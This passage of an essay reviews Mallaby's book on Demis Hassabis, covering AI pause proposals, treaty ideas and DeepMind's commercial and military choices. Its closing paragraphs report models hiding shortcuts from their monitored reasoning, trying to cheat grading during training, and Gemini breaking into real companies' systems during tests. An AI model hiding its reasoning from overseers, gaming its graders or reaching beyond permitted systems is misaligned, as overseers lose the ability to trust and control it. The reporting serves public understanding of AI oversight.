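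This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's claim in 2023 that a pause was no use unless the whole world joined. Amodei would like authoritarian governments to take part, but he argues that democracies can slow down without them by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will overtake them. Mallaby told Goldsmith that the lead is roughly two to six months. Hassabis now calls the direction of Amodei's proposal correct, but the slowdown might therefore last no longer than the pause he dismissed, and chips would keep improving during it, as they would have during the pause.

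Hassabis has been more consistent about monitoring. His July plan would provide an organisation to do it, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei's second essay, in November, also called for governments to have the power to block training, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next. Hassabis had also told Mallaby that he saw some hope in having only a few leading labs, and a coordinated slowdown is easiest in that situation. He now believes that AGI is a few years away and calls today's AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots", so he has good reason to accept a policy that once seemed pointless to him. But he does not explain in his plan or his September message which of his old objections he has dropped.

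On 30 November Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact would require developers to keep their systems under control, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. None of this requires a lab to slow down, so Hassabis could support it without saying more about the pace of AI development.

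The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found on 2 December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan therefore seems unlikely to begin soon. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", arguing that big labs could absorb the costs but makers of small custom models could not. Hassabis's exemption for smaller models addresses much of this complaint, but it might also let dangerous older models through.

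### Mallaby's treaty and Goldsmith's objections

Mallaby is stricter than Hassabis about open-weight models. Hassabis worries about their misuse, but his July plan would allow an open frontier model that passed the same tests as a closed one, and Google releases open-weight models itself. Mallaby calls open models "ridiculously dangerous" and would ban them at the frontier but allow small academic ones. He told Mounk about hackers who used Anthropic's Claude, and to a lesser extent ChatGPT, to steal electoral records in Mexico. The labs could cut the hackers off because the models ran on the labs' servers. They could not have done so if the hackers had been running a downloaded copy.

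He also wants a public agency to assess models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medicines, and the tax system to make labs set aside perhaps 20 percent of the cost of a large training run for safety research. Google has commercial reasons to make products its customers trust, but it would bear only a small part of the damage if terrorists used AI to wreck a country's infrastructure. Without public pressure, it will therefore spend too little on preventing such attacks.

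National rules would fail if people could download a Chinese model instead. Mallaby therefore wants a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An international agency would monitor large computing clusters, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Countries that accepted this monitoring and gave up open-weight frontier models would get access to advanced models, which they could adapt to their own languages and cultures. China would want something more, so Mallaby would have the United States relax its export controls on chips in exchange for China no longer releasing powerful open models.

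Mallaby supported the controls at first but turned against them because America's lead shrank under both Biden and Trump, and because he thought a lead of a few months was of little use when an adversary could wait to catch up before invading Taiwan. Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, answered that the aim was to slow China down, not to stop it. Mallaby conceded that six months might be enough to strengthen America's defences before China had anything like Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. If so, his bargain has a drawback, because selling China chips would leave defenders less time.

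Goldsmith had broader doubts about the treaty. Some countries stayed out of the nuclear treaty and built weapons, and its task was simpler because it is fairly clear what a nuclear weapon is. An AI treaty might have to cover chips, data, data centres, know-how and the models themselves, nearly all of which have peaceful uses. Inspectors would need extensive access to private companies in both the United States and China. He could not see how anyone would enforce the rules, or how an agreement between the two countries would restrain terrorists and third countries. Those groups might obtain dangerous AI even without open models.

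Mallaby replied that it would be defeatist not to try, and that the United States could enforce the rules by controlling chips and clusters. A lab in France, Canada or the Middle East needs American chips, investors or customers, so it would have to obey. Only China could build a separate supply, so he thinks an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be enough. This is a good answer for training new frontier models, because that takes a huge cluster, which is hard to hide and harder to equip in secret. It is weaker for using them, which takes much less hardware, and it does nothing about open models that people have already downloaded. American control of chips also would not get inspectors into a Chinese data centre. The bargain could reduce American leverage, although Washington could withhold the next generation of chips if China cheated.

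Mallaby has some evidence that China would at least negotiate. On an eight-day visit, he heard leading academics and company heads worry about AI acting against people. At the time, crowds were queuing outside Tencent's headquarters for help installing OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent run a person's computer. The government told people not to install it, so Chinese officials are evidently willing to restrain AI at home. Giving up open models would be a bigger sacrifice, because Chinese labs use them to win customers from stronger American rivals.

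Goldsmith also said that AI is becoming dangerous too quickly for a treaty to come in time, and Mallaby has no good answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came eleven years after the IAEA opened in 1957. Mallaby suggested to Mounk that Britain and other middle powers could begin talks with China now, but he thought the talks couldn't conclude until America had a new president, in 2029 at the earliest. That is about a year before Hassabis expects AGI. An agreement might come sooner, since the Mythos scare persuaded even the Trump administration to raise AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Otherwise, Mallaby thinks, governments may act only after a disaster like Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979.

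## Mallaby's judgment of DeepMind under commercial pressure

Without a treaty or binding national rules, Hassabis's promises about safety depended on what Google would accept while it competed with other labs. DeepMind's leaders tried to stop Sutskever from joining OpenAI in 2015, but they thought they were well ahead. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that they did not really worry about the competition until ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

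### ChatGPT and the merger

Before ChatGPT, Google lost little by keeping its chatbots in the laboratory, because no rival had a popular one. Releasing a chatbot that made things up could also damage Google's reputation for reliable information. After ChatGPT, waiting meant losing users. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public forgave errors much more readily than Google had assumed. ChatGPT's launch ended the period of gradual release. The LessWrong *Book review* notes that OpenAI had hurried the launch because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

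Hassabis told Mallaby just after the launch that "this is war", and about five months later he was still calling it wartime. Around then, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain. The two labs were eight time zones apart and had competed, and Mallaby says that anyone following business-school wisdom would have predicted chaos. He thinks the merger worked because of the "strike team", a method Hassabis had brought from making video games. At a chosen moment, managers suspend open-ended research and put everyone to work on one shared codebase with a fixed goal. Within about two and a half years, Gemini had overtaken OpenAI's models, though it has since fallen behind again.

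DeepMind had used strike teams for AlphaFold too, so the method is compatible with careful science. But Hassabis could keep the AlphaFold team working until he was satisfied with the results, whereas Gemini's timetable depended largely on OpenAI's progress. He recognised the problem, telling Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules work only if most nations agree to them.

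Mallaby argues that one lab's restraint achieves little, because if one or two labs are safe and the other eight are not, "you haven't improved global safety". This is roughly true of misuse, since an attacker can go to the least careful lab, but it is less true of accidents. If each of ten labs had an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, making two of them perfectly safe would modestly reduce the chance of at least one such accident, from about 18 percent to about 15 percent.

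A leading lab's restraint could have more effect if other labs depend on copying its models. In Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, Mallaby says that Chinese labs keep up by questioning each new American model and training their own on the answers. They could not do that with a model that its maker kept private. Still, restraint by one American lab would not hold back the others for long, and Google was no longer in the lead when ChatGPT came out.

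### What became of the promises

The evidence of failure is strongest for independent oversight. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, the board met once, and Google ended talks about a replacement in 2021. Mallaby's leaked documents and several journalists' reporting support this account. Hassabis now offers his own influence as the safeguard instead. The Millicosm *Book review* calls the original plan a complete failure, and Mallaby's account does not contradict this.

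The terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google barred military use of its technology. In 2018, after a staff revolt over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google also pledged publicly not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google withdrew the public pledge in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that by then Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli armed forces.

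Perrigo, who interviewed Hassabis for TIME, asked whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He added that open models had made capable AI available to everyone for any purpose. He said Google would concentrate on work it was uniquely suited to, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a "moral duty" to help. He insisted that the company's principles had not changed, because it had always weighed benefits against the risk of harm.

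A person can sincerely decide that democracies need AI for their defence, but that is a reason for giving up the 2014 promise, which was a ban and left Google no discretion. The argument about open models is weaker, because Hassabis conceded that they were not quite as good as the best closed ones, and Google releases open models itself.

His examples were also much narrower than the deal Google made in April 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the deal lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Mallaby accepts that Hassabis has slipped on this commitment.

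Caution before release was more a habit than a promise, and it is harder to judge. In November 2022 Hassabis told TIME that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". A few months later Google rushed out Bard, a chatbot that the Millicosm reviewer remembers as unreliable and annoying. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing an account of the model's safety tests. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google has also been slow to release some models, but the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, which missed its target dates in June and July 2026, is not evidence of caution. Engineers at the lab told Nolan that the model was late because Google had neglected coding.

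Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models despite Hassabis's warnings about misuse, though he did not break a promise in this case. Mallaby told Goldsmith that these models are dangerous by Hassabis's "own analysis". Google's releases are harder to excuse the closer they come to the frontier. Hassabis told Perrigo that he values small models because they can run on a person's own device and keep data private, and Mallaby himself would allow small academic models.

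### Mallaby's verdict

Mallaby gave his fullest verdict to Goldsmith in spring 2026, calling Hassabis's appeal to personal trust a "flimsy scaffolding" of reassurance for an alarmed world. He accepted that one could call it hypocrisy for Hassabis to race as fast as he could to build something he said was dangerous. Mallaby told Brunswick Review that Hassabis had gone through several theories about how to make AI safe and ended up asking people to trust him to steer responsibly.

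But Mallaby thinks Hassabis's concern is sincere. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis's mother raised him religiously and that being good to other people is very important to his sense of who he is. To show that he had not simply accepted Hassabis's account of himself, Mallaby told a story about a friend, a publisher who had never written code. While picking up his son from a birthday party at Hassabis's house, the friend told Hassabis that he should make two AI systems compete with each other. Although DeepMind was famous for having done roughly this with Go, Hassabis said it was a very good idea.

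The story shows that Hassabis is kind but will also tell people what they want to hear. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) says the book records Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees.

Hassabis's private efforts are better evidence of sincerity. He fought Google for years over the oversight board and suggested an international summit to Sunak, and he did not advertise either. He also encouraged Britain's AI Safety Institute, whose chief scientist came from DeepMind. Someone who wanted only a reputation for caution would have publicized these efforts. Mallaby also thinks Hassabis is still working for safety out of public view, but that is a guess, and the secrecy makes it hard to check.

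Mallaby thinks that under pressure Altman is the most likely of the lab leaders to choose speed and Amodei the most likely to choose safety, with Hassabis somewhere in between. Hassabis would be happy for governments to constrain every lab, including his own, but he does not want to hold back alone while competitors get ahead. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby mentions the "classic criticism" that Hassabis's desire to win distorts DeepMind's mission, and replies that such a drive is normal in successful founders. That may explain DeepMind's success, but it does not address whether the drive distorts its mission.

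Hassabis judges himself similarly. Mallaby told Goldsmith that, at the end of the book, Hassabis calls his situation paradoxical. He and Legg predicted around 2010 that AI would be very powerful by about 2030, and they have been central to making that happen. But Hassabis had also hoped to control the technology and make it safe, and "that hasn't worked".

Mallaby calls this the Oppenheimer syndrome, after Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Mallaby had planned to be tactful about the comparison, but Hassabis raised the Manhattan Project himself. DeepMind's first office stood near the London street crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and Hassabis liked the connection. In Mallaby's telling, Oppenheimer believed he could persuade President Truman not to use the bomb, or to hand the technology to the United Nations,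 and Truman threw him out. This account is slightly inaccurate, because the two men met in October 1945, after Truman had used two bombs.

The comparison is worse for Hassabis's original plan than Mallaby suggests. The Manhattan Project was one of Hassabis's models for a single careful lab. It gathered the best scientists in secret and stayed far ahead of everyone else, but they did not get to decide what happened to the bomb. Mallaby concludes that inventions often have "their own will", but Oppenheimer ran up against Truman's will. So even if DeepMind had never had a rival, Hassabis would still have needed a way to restrain its owner, or to restrain a government that wanted to take it over.

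### The argument about resigning

Mallaby defends Hassabis mainly by arguing that resigning would not help. If Hassabis took a professorship at Princeton, as he sometimes fantasises about doing, somebody else would run Google DeepMind and the race would continue. Mallaby is probably right about a quiet departure, but he says much less about the other options Hassabis had.

Hassabis could have left Google and explained why. Hinton left in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He did not stop the race, but his warnings changed the public debate, and he persuaded Mallaby to take the danger seriously. Hassabis, as the head of a leading lab, might have had even more effect. He could also have threatened to leave unless Google met particular conditions. That might have achieved more than leaving, because Google would have had something to gain by agreeing. But the threat would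 have worked only if Google believed it, and Google had already learned from Project Mario that he might not go.

Another was to stay and refuse to build or supply particular systems. Amodei did this in early 2026, when he told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other labs. Mallaby told Brunswick Review that one good person can take a stand and "it doesn't actually change what happens".

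The Pentagon could replace Anthropic so easily because the other labs, including Google, were willing to do the work. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, so a refusal by Google alone would not have kept AI off classified networks. But if Google had joined Anthropic in refusing, the Pentagon would have had fewer good models and found it harder to treat Anthropic as an eccentric. Each company can truthfully say its own refusal would change little, and if they all reason this way, nobody refuses. Amodei's stand also showed how refusing can hurt a company, and Hassabis might not have been able to make Google accept that harm. Mallaby says Hassabis prefers to pick his moments and act behind the scenes.

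The lab leaders could also have acted together, which would have addressed Hassabis's worry about being overtaken. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all supported him within a day. Their support has not yet slowed development, but it suggests that Hassabis had options other than racing or taking a chair at Princeton. If he had made a public appeal earlier, he might have found more support than he expected.

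### What the reviewers dispute

The Guardian's reviewer complained that Mallaby does not engage critically enough with Hassabis. Millicosm's review gives the example of Elixir, Hassabis's first company, which demonstrated its video game on computers more powerful than its customers would have. Google DeepMind was later caught doctoring a demonstration too, and the reviewer objects that Mallaby does not connect the two episodes. The omission matters because Hassabis is asking people to trust his word. However, the book does contain much of the case against him. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know* praises Mallaby's awareness of Hassabis's contradictions. For example, Hassabis says that power in itself does not interest him, yet he quietly forced Suleyman out of the company they had founded.

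The Critic's reviewer has a more basic objection, that Mallaby never asks whether Hassabis believes in AGI at all. The reviewer thinks that few serious researchers expect AGI soon, citing the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Yann LeCun, and that the idea may be a cynical way to raise money. But Mallaby does give evidence that Hassabis believes in it. As a teenager, Hassabis turned down more than a million dollars in today's money to study computer science, and he started DeepMind when hardly any investor would pay for AI research. He has also made some good forecasts. In 2025 he told Perrigo that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026. This makes the charge of cynicism hard to sustain, though it does not prove that AGI is near, since Hassabis's own test is whether an AI could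 have invented general relativity from what Einstein knew.

The Millicosm reviewer has a different reason for doubting that Hassabis really thought AI was about to transform the world. If he had, the reviewer argues, he would have put more effort into automated coding and less into quantum chemistry. The reviewer assumes that Hassabis wanted to reach AGI as fast as possible. Someone who wanted ten more years, and useful scientific tools in the meantime, might well have made the same choices.

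The LessWrong reviewer doubts Mallaby's suggestion that a race was inevitable. The nuclear treaties show that countries can cooperate even when they are more hostile to each other than America and China are, and much of Mallaby's own story is about Musk and Altman starting a rival lab for reasons that had nothing to do with China. The reviewer suspects that China is mostly an excuse for people who want to compete anyway. Mallaby's best reply is that technology companies were bidding against one another for researchers by 2012, so a race was likely even without Musk. But the race did not have to be this fast, as the false rumour behind ChatGPT's release shows. If the reviewer is right, Mallaby's defence of Hassabis is weaker, because someone who could have slowed the race bears more responsibility for it. Hassabis had at least one chance to do so, when he turned down OpenAI's proposal to join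 forces near the end.

### After the book

Mallaby reached his verdict while Hassabis was still running the lab. When Hassabis became chairman in August 2026, Google did not appoint a new chief executive. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. In a memo quoted by Axios, Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and "help influence what is to come".

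*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, nobody had pushed him out. He had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for about a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Engineers who spoke to Nolan thought the lab was losing some of its independence and power was moving to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Neither account is disinterested, since the engineers were anonymous and unhappy and Google had a reputation to protect, but the change in who reports to whom is not in doubt.

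The move weakens the argument for a seat at the table, because Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab when he believed AGI was close. He can still advise Pichai, and he may have more time to think about safety. One Google executive told Albergotti that the change would speed up AI development. Mallaby was right that somebody else would run the lab, but Hassabis's successor hasn't been in the job long enough to show how much difference the person makes. Software Engineering Daily's summary of its interview with Mallaby, published on 3 November, does not mention Hassabis's new job.

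More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months arguing against it internally without success and resigned publicly in June. A group of DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for a union in May. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Neither internal persuasion nor public protest reversed the deal, which gives some support to Mallaby's pessimism about individual stands. However, Turner and the others did not have Hassabis's standing, and Nolan does not report that Hassabis took their side.

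In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into the systems of three real companies during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer, so this is not evidence that Google was unusually careless. But it suggests that the careful intentions of a lab's leaders are not enough to stop its models from reaching real systems during tests, and Hassabis's appeal to trust rests largely on such intentions.

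Google's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, is a more encouraging sign of the company's openness. It describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Afterwards, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often, but the model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them. It had partly learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which is dangerous because researchers read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing. Google also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to cheat its grading during training.

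A company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to publish the training mistake, and other labs can learn from it. But Google chose the tests, judged the results and decided what to publish. The board that Hassabis asked for in 2014 would have made at least some of those decisions instead.
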